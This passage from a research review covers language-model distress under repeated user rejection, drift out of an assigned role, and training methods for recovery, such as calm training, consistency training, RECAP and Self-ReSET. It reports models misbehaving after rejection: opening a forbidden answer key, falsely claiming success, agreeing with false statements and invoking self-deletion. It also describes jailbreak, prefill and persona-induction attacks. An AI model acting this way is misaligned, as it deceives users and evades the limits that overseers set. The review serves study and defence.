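The distress returned faster after deeper cleaning. Shah and Africa suggest that a very calm history clashes more obviously with the renewed rejections. But a conversation cut at turn 10 also contained about twice as many old rejections as one cut at turn 5, which could also have sped up the return.

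From these results they conclude that frustration is "regenerated situationally". In their view, the model produces it anew whenever a user rejects its answers over several turns, rather than carrying it over from the history. The best evidence is that the calm answers gave so little protection. If the model were only continuing a pattern, up to ten calm responses to rejection should have made another likely.

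The experiment can't show that the history is unimportant, though, because the researchers rewrote only the model's half of it. All the user's earlier rejections were still in the context, and new ones kept arriving.

The delay before frustration returned is also hard to explain if the model's earlier answers had no effect. If the model responded only to repeated rejection, its first answer after the rewrite should have been as frustrated as before. Instead, the scores took several turns to climb back to 5. Conversations cut at turn 5 had originally reached 6 within five turns, so the second climb was no faster than the first. The researchers had selected conversations that climbed quickly, which may explain some of the difference in speed. Still, the calm rewrite seems to have undone much of the accumulated effect, which the new rejections then built up again.

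### How the model's own answers add to the distress

An earlier test by Soligo and colleagues shows more directly that the conversation history matters. The user kept rejecting Gemma's work, but on every turn the researchers replaced all of its previous answers with a note that the response had been omitted. On the impossible puzzles, the mean score still rose from 1.7 to 3.4, but by the fifth turn only about 14% of answers scored 5 or more, compared with about 80% in the full conversations.

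Rejection produces some frustration by itself, and the model's own answers seem to amplify it. This would explain why the effect of a single rewrite wore off. Shah and Africa rewrote the conversation history once but left the model's new answers unchanged. The first slightly frustrated answer then entered the context, where it could make the next one worse. Soligo and colleagues also hid each new answer, so this feedback loop could not restart.

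The note also hid the failed attempts, whereas the calm rewrites kept them. A model that can't read its mistakes may have less reason to apologise for them. Researchers could separate the two causes by rewriting each new answer calmly before the next rejection, leaving the mistakes in place. If frustration stayed low for 20 turns, the emotional language must have caused most of the amplification.

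The earlier answers have much the same effect whether or not they appear under the model's own speaker label. When Soligo and colleagues put the whole conversation into one user message, with the earlier answers quoted, 77% of the responses on impossible puzzles scored 5 or more by the eighth turn. So moving a transcript into a new chat would not be enough to clear its effect.

### When the rejections stop

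Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, tested what happens to the same Gemma model when the pressure ends. They ran 12 scenarios in each of several settings, with a matched control conversation for each scenario. The model's judged frustration averaged 4.6 after four rejections of ordinary requests, compared with 0.3 in the controls, and 5.8 after seven rejections on impossible puzzles, compared with 3.1. After a neutral message, identical in every conversation, it fell to nearly zero, although nobody had deleted or rewritten anything or reminded the model of its role.

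A history full of rejections did not make the model sound frustrated once the user stopped rejecting it, which supports part of Shah and Africa's claim. This also helps explain why changing the history seems to work in some experiments and not in others.

| Experiment | Change to the history | Pressure afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shnaidman, context removal | Deleted | Ended | Baseline restored in all 14 pairs |
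| Shnaidman, reset request | None | Ended | Baseline restored in 2 of 14 pairs |
| Jhaveri and colleagues | None | Ended | Judged frustration close to zero |
| Shah and Africa | Model's answers rewritten once | Continued | High frustration again within 5 to 7 turns |
| Soligo and colleagues | Model's answers hidden on every turn | Continued | About 14% of answers highly frustrated, instead of about 80% |

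Context removal worked for Shnaidman partly because the simulated user made no further false claims. If Shah and Africa had deleted the whole history and then started rejecting answers again, the same kind of conversation would have started over. In Soligo and colleagues' test, such conversations took eight turns to reach a mean of 5.5. Deleting the context would have delayed the distress without making the model better at coping with rejection.

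Ending the pressure is not always enough. Shnaidman's reset request usually fell short, perhaps because the false claim had been about the final question, so the earlier text still seemed relevant. Jhaveri and colleagues used the same neutral message after every kind of conversation, so it can't have been about a particular puzzle, and the earlier rejections had little bearing on it.

That message also shows how easily a reminder could get undeserved credit. If an operator sends a reminder in place of the next rejection, frustration may disappear because that turn contains no rejection. A fair test would compare the reminder with a placebo, then test both in conversations where the rejections continue.

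### A calm tone is not a full recovery

Jhaveri and colleagues gave Gemma a standard mood questionnaire in a separate copy of the conversation. After the neutral message, its self-reported negative feelings were still raised, even though the judge could no longer detect frustration in its tone. A questionnaire about mood makes the earlier rejections relevant again, so the model may have inferred a suitable answer from the transcript. It's also possible that some internal effect outlasted the emotional language.

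Rejection also made the model misbehave more often. In a further experiment, Gemma received either seven rejections or seven neutral replies, and then had a chance to misbehave, for example by claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle or by agreeing with a false statement. It misbehaved 65% of the time after the rejections and 49% of the time after the neutral replies. Nearly all of the increase came from Gemma opening an answer key it had been told not to read, which was 38 percentage points more common after the rejections.

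Two measures of frustration and desperation taken from the model's activations predicted whether it would misbehave, even after the researchers accounted for the number of rejections. Because how frustrated its replies sounded did not predict misbehaviour, an operator who monitors only their tone could miss the internal change. But the effect was limited, because the same model was no worse at correcting arithmetic errors after being rejected.

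These opportunities came straight after the rejections. Researchers could test whether conduct recovers along with tone by sending the neutral message before offering the answer key.

### Gemma 4

*Failing to Ragebait the New Gemma* (Dhoot, Shah and Africa, 2026) repeated the rejection test on Gemma 4, the next generation of Google's model. Gemma 4 showed far less frustration than Gemma 3, though its frustration still rose over the conversation and was slightly higher than that of models from other developers. It never used the self-deletion command.

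They then edited the model's first six answers to sound more frustrated. Gemma 3's frustration scores stayed at that level, further evidence that its history matters. Gemma 4's scores dropped sharply on the following turns, although on maths puzzles they remained above its usual level, but below 5. A newer model can therefore recover from a distressed history without a reminder, much as Claude Opus 4.5 often did when it took over from older models in conversations about self-harm. However, Gemma 4 might have recognised the edited answers as unlike its own and given them less weight.

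Dhoot and colleagues found no clear reason for the improvement. Gemma 4 may keep to its assistant role more firmly. Along the Assistant Axis that Lu and colleagues identified, its activations stayed closer than Gemma 3's to those of a neutral coding conversation. Alternatively, training may have taught the model to express less frustration without changing anything else.

The model's written reasoning gives some evidence against the second possibility, that Gemma 4 was only hiding its frustration from the user. If it were, its reasoning should sound more frustrated than its replies. Instead, its replies sounded somewhat more frustrated as the conversation went on, while its reasoning stayed detached and analytical. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, frustration rose in both. But Dhoot and colleagues warn that these measurements are imprecise, and training could have changed the tone of the reasoning as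 well.

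## Training a model to hold its role or return to it

Rewriting Gemma 3's earlier answers kept it calm for only a few turns, and Shah and Africa concluded that only changing the model itself would help. Further training can make a model less likely to leave its role or teach it to come back after it has left. To prevent Inès from slipping into English, the language school would train the model to answer in French while a student keeps asking for English. To teach it to return to French, the school would start training from conversations that already contain twenty English answers and reward the model for answering the next question in French.

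Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other, as the version of Gemma that Soligo and colleagues trained to stay calm shows.

### Preference training on 280 pairs

Soligo and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which changes a model's weights so that the preferred of two answers to the same prompt becomes more likely relative to the other. To get calm answers, they gave Gemma 3 27B impossible number puzzles along with their reassuring text. They kept the conversations in which every answer scored 0 or 1 for frustration, then deleted the reassurance. They paired these calm answers with 280 answers to the same puzzles, at the same point in the conversation, that had scored 3 or more.

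Training the model once on the 280 pairs cut the share of high-frustration answers (those scoring 5 or more) from 35% to 0.3%. The training conversations had at most three turns and contained only number puzzles, but the improvement held in eight-turn conversations and on everyday requests. The model's scores on tests of mathematics, reasoning and emotional understanding did not fall.

Training the model to imitate 650 calm answers, mixed with ordinary training examples but without frustrated answers for comparison, did not reduce its frustration. When the calm answers came from a model playing an enthusiastic teacher, frustration rose slightly. The model trained on these answers wrote 1,074 words on average when users rejected its puzzle answers in an angry, disappointed or sarcastic tone, compared with 447 for the original model. Soligo and colleagues suggest that the extra text left more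 room for emotional language. The model may also have needed frustrated answers to learn what to avoid, but training with and without them differed in other ways, including the learning rate.

Some of the preferred answers were not especially calm. In one that the judge scored 0, Gemma writes, "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase." That should have counted as negative emotion under the scoring rules. The low scores after training may therefore miss some mild distress, though probably not breakdowns like the original model's.

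### Starting inside a distressed answer

The same calm-trained Gemma still scored 5 or more in 38% of its continuations when it started near the end of a very distressed answer. That rate was lower than the original chat model's but similar to the pre-trained version's.

The training made distress very rare but did not teach the model to recover from it reliably. This may be because the preferred answers in the training pairs scored 0 or 1 from beginning to end, so none showed a move from serious distress to calm. Extreme distress was also rare among the 280 rejected answers, of which two-thirds scored exactly 3 and only 8 scored 7 or more.

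The 38% figure may overstate how often the model failed to recover, because the judge scored only the most negative passage in each continuation. A model that finished one distressed sentence and then calmed down would get the same score as one that stayed distressed. Scoring the beginning and end of each continuation separately would distinguish the two.

### Consistency training

Consistency training teaches a model to behave the same way under pressure as it does without pressure. Gautam and colleagues compared four versions in their June 2026 paper. The most successful was bias-augmented consistency training, which works on the text the model writes.

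To make the training data, the researchers rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers to 50 everyday requests and 15 trick puzzles for up to 20 turns, and picked out every answer that scored 5 or more for frustration. They kept the context before each of these answers but replaced the answer with a calm one that the same model had written when given only the original question. Another model sometimes adjusted the calm answer's tone. This produced 1,868 examples, which they mixed with an equal number of ordinary instructions.

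The replacements come from the model's own undisturbed behaviour, so no one has to write ideal answers. Training teaches the model to match that behaviour, including any faults in it. Gautam and colleagues cite earlier work showing that consistency training can reinforce a model's existing misalignment.

The other three versions train the model to have matching internal activity with and without the pressure. As a control, the researchers trained another copy on 1,868 ordinary instructions. The table shows how each model behaved over 20 turns of rejection.

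| Measure | No further training | Ordinary instructions | Consistency of text | Consistency of internal activity (three versions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High frustration at turn 20, everyday requests | 62.4% | 78.4% | 0% | 84.8 to 89.6% |
| High frustration at turn 20, trick puzzles | 89.3% | 46.7% | 0% | 86.7 to 94.7% |
| Self-deletion, everyday requests | 42% | 18% | 2% | 32 to 45% |
| Self-deletion, trick puzzles | 47% | 9% | 0% | 36 to 43% |

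The internal versions probably failed because they need the same words in both contexts. A jailbreak usually adds text around a request, so the model's internal activity on the request can be compared with and without the added text. Here the clean context contained only the original question, so the rejected answers and the rejections had no counterpart there, and the training could meet its objective without making the model calm.

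These tests all started with a new conversation, so they measured prevention. The training data may also have taught Gemma to recover from distress. The contexts came from conversations in which Gemma was already frustrated, and they probably included its earlier distressed answers. The paper's formula for the context lists only the question and the rejections, but its discussion describes complete conversations. If the contexts did include the distressed answers, many of the examples showed the model becoming calm again on its next turn. Researchers could test whether it learned this by giving the trained model ten turns of the original model's distress and seeing how it continues.

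### Side effects on refusals and personas

The calm-trained model also refused more harmful requests, although its training data contained none. Its refusal rate on 179 such requests rose from 49% to 87%. Ordinary instruction training raised the rate to 65%, so about 22 of the 38 points seem to come from the consistency training.

However, the paper contradicts itself on this result. In the main text, Gautam and colleagues present the same two figures as a rise in successful attacks, and argue that a model trained to stay calm keeps engaging when it should refuse. In the appendix, they label the figures refusal rates, as Shah and Africa do in their earlier post. The figures are more likely to be refusal rates, but the contradiction makes this weak evidence that calm training improves safety.

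The effect of calm training on personas depended on whether the biographical facts came before or after the question. With the facts before the question, the calm-trained model's average alignment score across five harmful personas rose from 52.6 to 62.5, and about two-thirds of this gain came from the Hitler persona. With the facts after the question, the average fell from 77.8 to 48.0, and all five personas scored lower. Ordinary instruction training also lowered this average, to 67.8, so perhaps a third of the loss would have followed from any similar amount of training. Shah and Africa had reported no significant change with the facts after the question, but the later paper has the fuller comparison.

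Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned to respond cooperatively and treated facts after the question as an instruction to role-play. If so, the same training might make a role reminder placed after the question more effective, but it might also make the model more responsive to a user who tries to change its role there.

Training directly against persona induction worked much better when the facts came first. The researchers used 200 examples with facts about Hitler and 200 ordinary ones. With the text-based method, the model stopped identifying as any of the 44 characters, although 43 of them were not in the training data. Training on facts about Gandhi had the same result, so the model seems to have learned a general rule against adopting a persona from biographical facts.

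That rule could be inconvenient for operators who assign roles, because the model stopped identifying as Marie Curie as well as Hitler, and a school might describe Inès partly through facts about her life. The test didn't explicitly ask the model to play anyone, so it doesn't show whether the model would still accept a role from a system prompt. One of the internal methods also eliminated the personas, but the average alignment score with benign characters fell from 90 to 60.

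Calm training had mixed effects on sycophancy. The model resisted misleading hints in multiple-choice questions 71% of the time, up from 65%, but ordinary instruction training did better, at 74%. When a prompt included a distracting argument, the rate of biased answers rose by 14.4 percentage points. Gautam and colleagues think the model had learned to engage politely with other views when it should have pushed back. The model's score on a general-knowledge exam fell from 78.6% to 77.5%.

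Shah and Africa argue that frustration, jailbreaks and sycophancy all occur when the context pulls a model out of its assistant role and into another one it learned in pre-training. If so, training against one should help with the others. The best evidence is that training on jailbreaks alone cut Gemma's mean frustration on the trick puzzles from 4.50 to 0.81, almost as much as training on frustration did. But the model did worse with late persona facts and distracting arguments, so it did not learn to hold its role against every kind of pressure.

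### Answers that begin badly and turn back

To learn to return to its role, a model needs training examples in which something has already gone wrong. According to Miah and colleagues, Qi and colleagues traced part of the jailbreak problem to safety training that concentrates on the first few tokens of an answer. In 2024, Qi's group trained models on answers that start harmfully and then recover. The same year, another group's paper, *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to produce a special token when an answer had become unsafe, and then start again safely.

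These methods rely on a fixed set of examples, and a model may not generalise from them. In the Any-Depth Alignment experiments, Gemma 2 9B trained in this way refused only about half of the requests after a long harmful opening.

Gautam and colleagues' consistency training for prefills is a more thorough version of the idea. It trains the model to give, at every position in an inserted harmful opening, the next-token probabilities it would have given at the start of a clean answer, where it would normally refuse. Before training, such openings raised compliance with harmful requests by 52 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and by 36 in Gemma 3 27B. After training, they had no effect on either model's compliance in a test of 50 new prompts.

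### Training on flawed reasoning

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, which gives them more chances both to go wrong and to correct themselves. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) began by showing that such models readily follow a bad start. They took the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe of five DeepSeek models and made the other four continue from there. On average, the share of harmful requests those four answered safely fell from 58% to 37%.

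Their remedy, RECAP, trains a model to recover from flawed reasoning. It uses reinforcement learning: the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. For half of the safety-related prompts, the researchers inserted 500 words of flawed reasoning before the model began writing. They gave harmful requests unsafe reasoning from a weakly trained model, and harmless requests overcautious reasoning from a model trained to refuse. The reward depended on the final answer, so a model that followed the inserted reasoning scored badly. Training changed the probabilities only of the text the model wrote itself, not of the inserted reasoning.

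The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The middle column is the same reinforcement learning without the flawed openings.

| Test | Before training | Without flawed openings | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful requests | 57.8% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| The same, after flawed reasoning | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| Safe answers to jailbreaks | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
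| Helpful answers to harmless prompts that look dangerous | 90.4% | 78.0% | 91.9% |
| Mathematics problems solved | 81.0% | 82.2% | 83.6% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model safer but more likely to refuse harmless requests. RECAP avoided this increase in refusals, probably because it also trained the model to recover from excessive caution.

When Peng and colleagues opened the model's responses with safe reasoning instead of flawed reasoning, the model did worse than with no inserted opening, presumably because it could earn the reward by continuing what it was given. When every harmful prompt came with flawed reasoning, the model did not learn to begin safely by itself. Reminders could cause a similar problem. If a school trained Inès only on conversations that contained a reminder, the model might learn to depend on the reminder.

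Peng and colleagues also tested whether recovery lasts under repeated pressure. After the model answered, they added text telling it to disregard its earlier reasoning and start over, then inserted the flawed opening again. Over three rounds, the share of safe answers fell from 98.7% to 97.4% for the RECAP model and from 79.2% to 69.7% for the model trained without flawed openings. This is better evidence of lasting recovery than a single good answer, though each test involved only one request.

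The model had not simply learned to spot where an inserted opening ended. In 69% of the cases where it reconsidered its reasoning, it first did so more than a quarter of the way through what it wrote. With no inserted text, it reconsidered in 74% of its answers to jailbreaks, compared with 44% for the model trained without flawed openings.

The model didn't always need to reconsider in writing, either. In one test, the researchers supplied all the reasoning and made the model answer immediately, and it still answered safely 98% of the time. Part of what the model learned may be to ignore bad reasoning when it begins its final answer, much as a new role marker gives a model another chance to refuse.

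### Training on the model's own mistakes

In RECAP, the flawed reasoning comes from other models and stays the same throughout training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-ReSET* that such a fixed set covers too few of the mistakes a model actually makes, especially as those mistakes change. Their method collects new mistakes during training.

The model first reasons about a training prompt in the normal way. A separate safety model then labels the reasoning token by token. If it labels two tokens in a row as unsafe, the software cuts the reasoning at the first unsafe point and stores everything up to there, along with the prompt. The store holds 256 of these prefixes and discards the oldest when it is full. The model then restarts from a stored prefix and writes several continuations. Each earns a reward r based on its final answer:

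r = 1 if the request is harmful and the answer is safe

r = 1 if the request is harmless and the answer is safe and not a refusal

r = 0 otherwise

Training makes the successful continuations more likely. The software uses stored prefixes when there are any and ordinary prompts otherwise. It does not store new mistakes from restarted reasoning, because errors could then accumulate.

Zhang and colleagues trained three models on 3,000 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. The table compares each model before and after training. The mathematics columns give the average share of problems solved across two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

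| Model | Safe answers to jailbreaks | Harmless prompts answered | Mathematics, 2024 | Mathematics, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 7B | 48.1% → 91.3% | 91.2% → 96.4% | 51.9% → 52.9% | 37.5% → 37.3% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama 8B | 48.8% → 94.6% | 96.4% → 98.4% | 44.4% → 47.1% | 24.6% → 25.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 56.0% → 95.1% | 98.8% → 96.4% | 60.0% → 62.3% | 47.7% → 46.9% |

The side effects were small on average. Qwen3 8B refused slightly more harmless prompts, and two of the models did slightly worse on the 2025 mathematics problems. The 7-billion-parameter model had a larger drop when it was given 16 attempts at each 2025 problem. The share it solved at least once fell from 70.0% to 63.3%, which is only two problems on a 30-problem exam.

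The researchers tested recovery directly by making the models continue from unsafe reasoning of different lengths, which they had collected from jailbreaks. The table shows how often the final answer was safe.

| Model and training | After 50 tokens | After 250 | After 750 | After all the unsafe reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, before training | 13.7% | 11.5% | 9.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen 7B, RECAP | 38.9% | 21.4% | 17.6% | 14.5% |
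| Qwen 7B, Self-ReSET | 74.8% | 55.0% | 44.3% | 39.7% |
| Llama 8B, before training | 17.9% | 10.6% | 15.4% | 13.0% |
| Llama 8B, RECAP | 72.4% | 56.9% | 43.1% | 40.7% |
| Llama 8B, Self-ReSET | 82.1% | 76.4% | 62.6% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, before training | 7.5% | 5.7% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, RECAP | 60.4% | 45.3% | 39.6% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, Self-ReSET | 87.7% | 84.9% | 84.9% | 81.1% |

Self-ReSET did best at every length. Zhang and colleagues describe its recovery as stable, which is fair for Qwen3 8B, but Qwen 7B's recovery rate nearly halved as the unsafe reasoning grew longer. The method may be partly responsible. It cuts each mistake at the first unsafe point, so the model gets little practice in recovering from long stretches of unsafe reasoning. That would matter for roles too, since operators often notice drift only after many bad answers.

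The comparison with RECAP is less certain. RECAP's code was not public, so Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the method and trained it on their own data. The rebuilt version's recovery rates were far below the 98.7% that Peng and colleagues reported for their Llama model. Zhang and colleagues' test was harder, since it combined jailbreaks with unsafe reasoning that had already led to harm, but the rebuilt version may also have been weaker than the original.

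Self-ReSET also often failed on unsafe reasoning that looked harmless. In a test that introduced harmful intent gradually, the trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered safely 23.5% of the time and the trained Llama model 37%. Both had scored zero before training.

### A safe answer and an unchanged state

Self-ReSET's reward depends only on the final answer, so a model can earn it either by reconsidering its unsafe reasoning or by continuing that reasoning to the end and then refusing. The researchers' measure of recovery counts any safe answer that follows unsafe reasoning, so it doesn't separate these cases either. In one example, the trained model changes direction partway through, after its reasoning describes a request about deceiving a breathalyser as looking like a trick. Using the safety model to label the reasoning just before each answer as well would show more clearly how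 often this happens.

The safety model also misses some unsafe reasoning. In a check against GPT-4o's judgements, 94% of the passages it flagged were unsafe, but it flagged only about 65% of the unsafe ones. Self-ReSET therefore trains mainly on mistakes that are relatively easy to detect, which may help explain its trouble with disguised harm.

Calm training raises a similar question, because it might remove distressed language while leaving whatever produced the distress in place. Soligo and colleagues give two reasons to think that preference training changed more than Gemma's wording. Training only the last 20 layers, which are closest to the written output, was not enough to make Gemma calm. Training five layers near the middle worked almost as well as training all of them.

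The researchers also measured emotion inside the network by converting activations from its middle layers into scores for the tokens the model might write, then averaging the scores for about 1,200 emotion-related tokens. When the original model processed a frustrated conversation, its anger score averaged 0.6 standard deviations above normal by the end of the first turn. When the calm-trained model processed the same text, none of its negative-emotion scores exceeded 0.2.

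This is evidence of an internal change, but the measure depends on which words the model is likely to produce. Training that made it avoid emotional words could lower the scores without changing how rejection affects the rest of its behaviour. The calm-trained model also continued many distressed answers in a distressed way, so lower scores did not guarantee recovery.

Testing how calm-trained models behave would help, because Gemma's tone did not predict its misbehaviour in Jhaveri and colleagues' experiments. If these models still opened a forbidden answer key more often after rejections, the training would have fixed their tone but not the more important problem, their misbehaviour. Soligo and colleagues warn that this could be a bigger concern in capable models, which might act on a state they no longer express. They are especially cautious about training emotion out of written reasoning,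 because developers would lose a useful warning sign.

### From one answer to a conversation

RECAP and Self-ReSET teach a model to recover before it has finished answering a single request. In a conversation, the model has already completed the bad answer and the user has replied to it, so the model has to depart from its own earlier answers, possibly while the user asks for more like them. A new turn could make this easier, as a role marker does within an answer, but many earlier bad answers could make it harder.

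Some training uses whole conversations, but mainly to prevent drift. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) expanded single questions about images into dialogues of one to ten turns and used them for reinforcement learning. In its example, a harmful request arrives in four parts. The original model drifts from neutral advice into unsafe instructions. The trained model keeps refusing the harmful details, so the example doesn't show a model recovering after it has complied.

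*SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) comes closer to trained reminders. A separate moderator model monitors the conversation and, when it detects a risk, adds its reasoning and a warning to the user's prompt. Training teaches the moderator when to intervene and what to write, but it doesn't change the model that receives the warning. That model may therefore respond to the warning no better than to any other reminder. In that respect, the warning resembles the behaviour-specific instructions for Leins and colleagues' drifting students.

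Self-ReSET could be adapted to train the model that receives the reminder. The school would let the model play Inès until it broke her rules, save the conversation and restart with the student's next question. The model would earn a reward for answering in simple French and correcting the student's mistakes. The school should save some conversations after one English answer and others after twenty, so that the model practises returning to the role after both short and long lapses. It should also include undisturbed conversations, given what happened when all of RECAP's harmful prompts started with flawed reasoning.

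Half of the restarted conversations could include a reminder. Testing the trained model with and without one would then show whether it had learned to return to its role unprompted or only when reminded. In some conversations, the student should also type a false reminder, such as a claim that Inès now teaches in English, and the training should reward the model for ignoring it. Otherwise the training could make the role easier to change.

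The reward would be harder to design than it is for safety, because each assigned role needs its own test, while the same safety classifier can judge answers to many different requests. A program can check whether Inès answered in French, but another model or a teacher would have to judge whether she corrected the right mistakes in language simple enough for that student. The training would reproduce any errors in their judgements.

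## Testing how long a recovery lasts

A model that has returned to its role can lose it again a few messages later. *Learning from Mistakes* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in conversations where people deliberately tried to make a model misbehave. Nobody reminded the model of its role, so any recovery happened without help.

The attackers were 48 master's students in Rome, who had two hours to jailbreak a model with 7 billion parameters and wrote mostly in Italian. The researchers kept 597 of the conversations, with 2,454 turns in total. Llama Guard, a model that classifies harmful content, labelled every user message and answer as safe or unsafe.

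### Safety trajectories

A safety trajectory is a plot of these labels turn by turn. In one seven-turn example, the model gave four unsafe answers, then a safe one, an unsafe one and a safe one. Misalignment length is the number of turns a model stays unsafe before it recovers, which here was four the first time and one the second. Recovery duration is the number of turns the model then stays safe. A recovery is temporary if another unsafe answer follows, and lasting (the researchers call it "absolute") if the model stays safe until the conversation ends.

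The researchers labelled the conversations twice, with a smaller and a larger version of Llama Guard.

| Measure | Smaller labelling model | Larger labelling model |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues with an unsafe answer | 33.8% | 32.3% |
| Dialogues with a recovery | 14.6% | 11.1% |
| Dialogues with more than one recovery | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Average misalignment length, in turns | 1.63 | 2.14 |
| Average recovery duration, in turns | 3.69 | 2.34 |

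About a third of the dialogues turned unsafe, and the model later recovered in between 34% and 43% of those. But the students usually moved on to a new task once an attack had worked, which gave the model no chance to recover. The average dialogue had about four turns, while those in which the model recovered had eight to ten. The recovery rate therefore depends partly on how long the students kept going.

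The end of a conversation also cuts short the measured duration of a recovery. A model that recovers on the last turn gets a duration of one, however long it would have stayed safe. In the seven-turn example, the "lasting" recovery is a single safe answer to a harmless message. Counting only the recoveries that ended in a relapse would not solve this, because it would exclude those that outlasted their conversations, which are probably the longest.

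The labels are also unreliable. The smaller model agreed with human annotators on 77% of conversations and the larger one on 70%, and about five-sixths of these agreements were on safe conversations. Part of the disagreement arose because the annotators judged whether the whole attack had succeeded, while Llama Guard counted a conversation as unsafe if even one answer was unsafe.

Labelling errors can create recoveries that never happened. If a labeller flags 3% of safe answers as failures, about a quarter of ten-turn conversations with no real failure will contain at least one false failure, usually followed by an apparent recovery. Errors can also split a long recovery into short ones. For hate speech, the average recovery lasted 5.8 turns based on the smaller model's labels and 2.3 based on the larger model's.

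### A design with five arms

A controlled experiment could avoid most of these problems. The design proposed below is not an established standard, but earlier studies have used most of its parts.

Suppose the language school has conversations in which Inès has slid into English and stopped correcting mistakes. It copies each one, as *ContextEcho* did with coding sessions, and treats the copies differently.

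| Arm | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Clean baseline | A conversation of similar length in which Inès never slipped |
| No intervention | The conversation with the slide into English |
| Role reminder | The same conversation, then "You are Inès, and this lesson is in French" |
| Placebo reminder | The same conversation, then a note of equal length about the lesson timetable |
| Context removal | The system prompt and the conversation up to the point where the slide began |

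The test needs an arm with no intervention because some improvement would happen anyway. If the school picks conversations in which the last few answers were bad, the next answers will probably be somewhat better by chance alone. The placebo arm measures how much any interruption helps. In *ContextEcho*, the placebo had about a third of the reminder's effect.

The school could also write the lapses itself, so that every model starts from the same mistakes. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) did this with customer-service agents, planting an error at the start of each dialogue to study recovery separately from prevention. They measured whether the agent then completed the user's task, which doesn't show whether a similar request would cause another error later. A model might also detect that it didn't write the planted lapses.

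After the intervention, each conversation continues in one of three ways: the student goes back to asking about verbs, keeps asking for English, or applies a new kind of pressure, such as insisting that corrections are discouraging.

The neutral continuation matters because a model's behaviour doesn't always improve when the user's messages do. Gemma 3 stopped sounding frustrated after one neutral message, but in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, models gave fewer and fewer safe answers even as the simulated user's messages became safer.

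A model that never slipped may also give in under renewed pressure, so the school should apply the same pressure in some conversations where Inès has not slipped. If the reminded Inès switches to English sooner than an Inès facing these requests for the first time, her earlier lapse has left her easier to push out of her role.

At 1, 5, 10 and 20 turns after the intervention, the school copies the conversation again, asks a test question in the copy and then discards the copy. Stopping at five turns could miss most of the failures. When Tang and colleagues had a simulated user argue for a stereotype, GPT-5.6 Terra never endorsed it within five turns but endorsed it in 20% of conversations within 25 turns. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 41% to 62% over the same turns. Their simulated user adapted to each answer and was much more effective than a fixed script. A script makes the arms easier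 to compare, so the school could use one first and then repeat the experiment with an adaptive student.

The test question should measure something the reminder doesn't specify. The reminder here mentions French but not corrections, so the student's test message could contain three mistakes, and Inès would score one point for each one she corrects. Asking her who she is would be a useful extra check, but it would only test how she describes herself.

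The task must also leave room for improvement. *ContextEcho* first ran its format test on tasks that the model passed on all 900 attempts, with or without a reminder. It then introduced harder tasks and kept only those that the model passed between 30% and 90% of the time without a reminder.

If the model can reason before it answers, the school should test it with reasoning on and off. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a reasoning model on medical advice, varying the share that was harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers barely changed until 90% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, they shifted steadily as the share grew. That drift came from training rather than context, but reasoning might similarly hide that a reminder has only partly restored the role.

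### The recovered share

The clean and untreated arms give the reminder's score a scale. At turn k after the intervention,

recovered share = (reminded score − untreated score) / (clean score − untreated score)

A share of 0% means the reminder had no effect, and 100% means the model is back at its clean baseline. Shnaidman's hysteresis gap also compares a repaired model with its baseline, but only at one point in time and without a model left unrepaired for comparison. In the following invented example, the scores are the average number of mistakes corrected out of three, with a neutral continuation.

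| Arm | Score at turn 1 | Score at turn 10 | Recovered share at turn 1 | Recovered share at turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean baseline | 2.8 | 2.8 | 100% | 100% |
| No intervention | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Role reminder | 2.7 | 1.9 | 94% | 44% |
| Placebo reminder | 1.6 | 1.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Context removal | 2.7 | 2.7 | 94% | 94% |

The reminder's recovery at turn 1 is (2.7 − 1.2) / (2.8 − 1.2) = 1.5 / 1.6, or 94%. At turn 10 it is 0.7 / 1.6, or 44%. In a test that stopped after one answer, the reminder would score as high as deleting the context. The placebo's recovery is 25%, so the content of the reminder accounts for only 69 of the 94 percentage points.

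A share above 100% indicates that the model has overshot, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in *ContextEcho*, where its share would be about 340%.

The formula is unreliable when the context did little damage. It gives about −3,700% for Claude Opus 4.1, which scored slightly higher after the coding session than after filler text. The school should calculate the share only where the clean and untreated scores clearly differ, and always report the scores themselves.

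The recovery figure also depends on the denominator. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) measured how much helpfulness cautious models regained when a user explained that a suspicious-looking request was harmless. They divided the gain by the model's score when it had the explanation from the start, without subtracting its initial score from that denominator. GPT-5 mini rose from 37.6% to 74.8% of the information the user needed, passing the 72.1% it gave with the explanation from the start. Its recovery figure was only 51.6%, whereas the formula above would give 108%. Zheng and colleagues warn that their figure can also be too high when the denominator is small, as with one model that scored 166%.

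Each score needs repeated runs. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), a study of agents whose tools malfunction, counted an agent as recovered only if it left its task in exactly the same final state as in its own fault-free run. But two fault-free runs matched each other only 63% of the time, so even a perfect recovery would have scored about 63%.

Kaplan recommends checking for such noise by comparing two samples from an unchanged model, which should not differ on average. In Kaplan's tests, the model's own variability added more noise than the judge did, so extra questions improved precision more than a better judge would have. The school should also treat each original conversation as one unit when it calculates confidence intervals, because four copies of the same conversation are not independent evidence.

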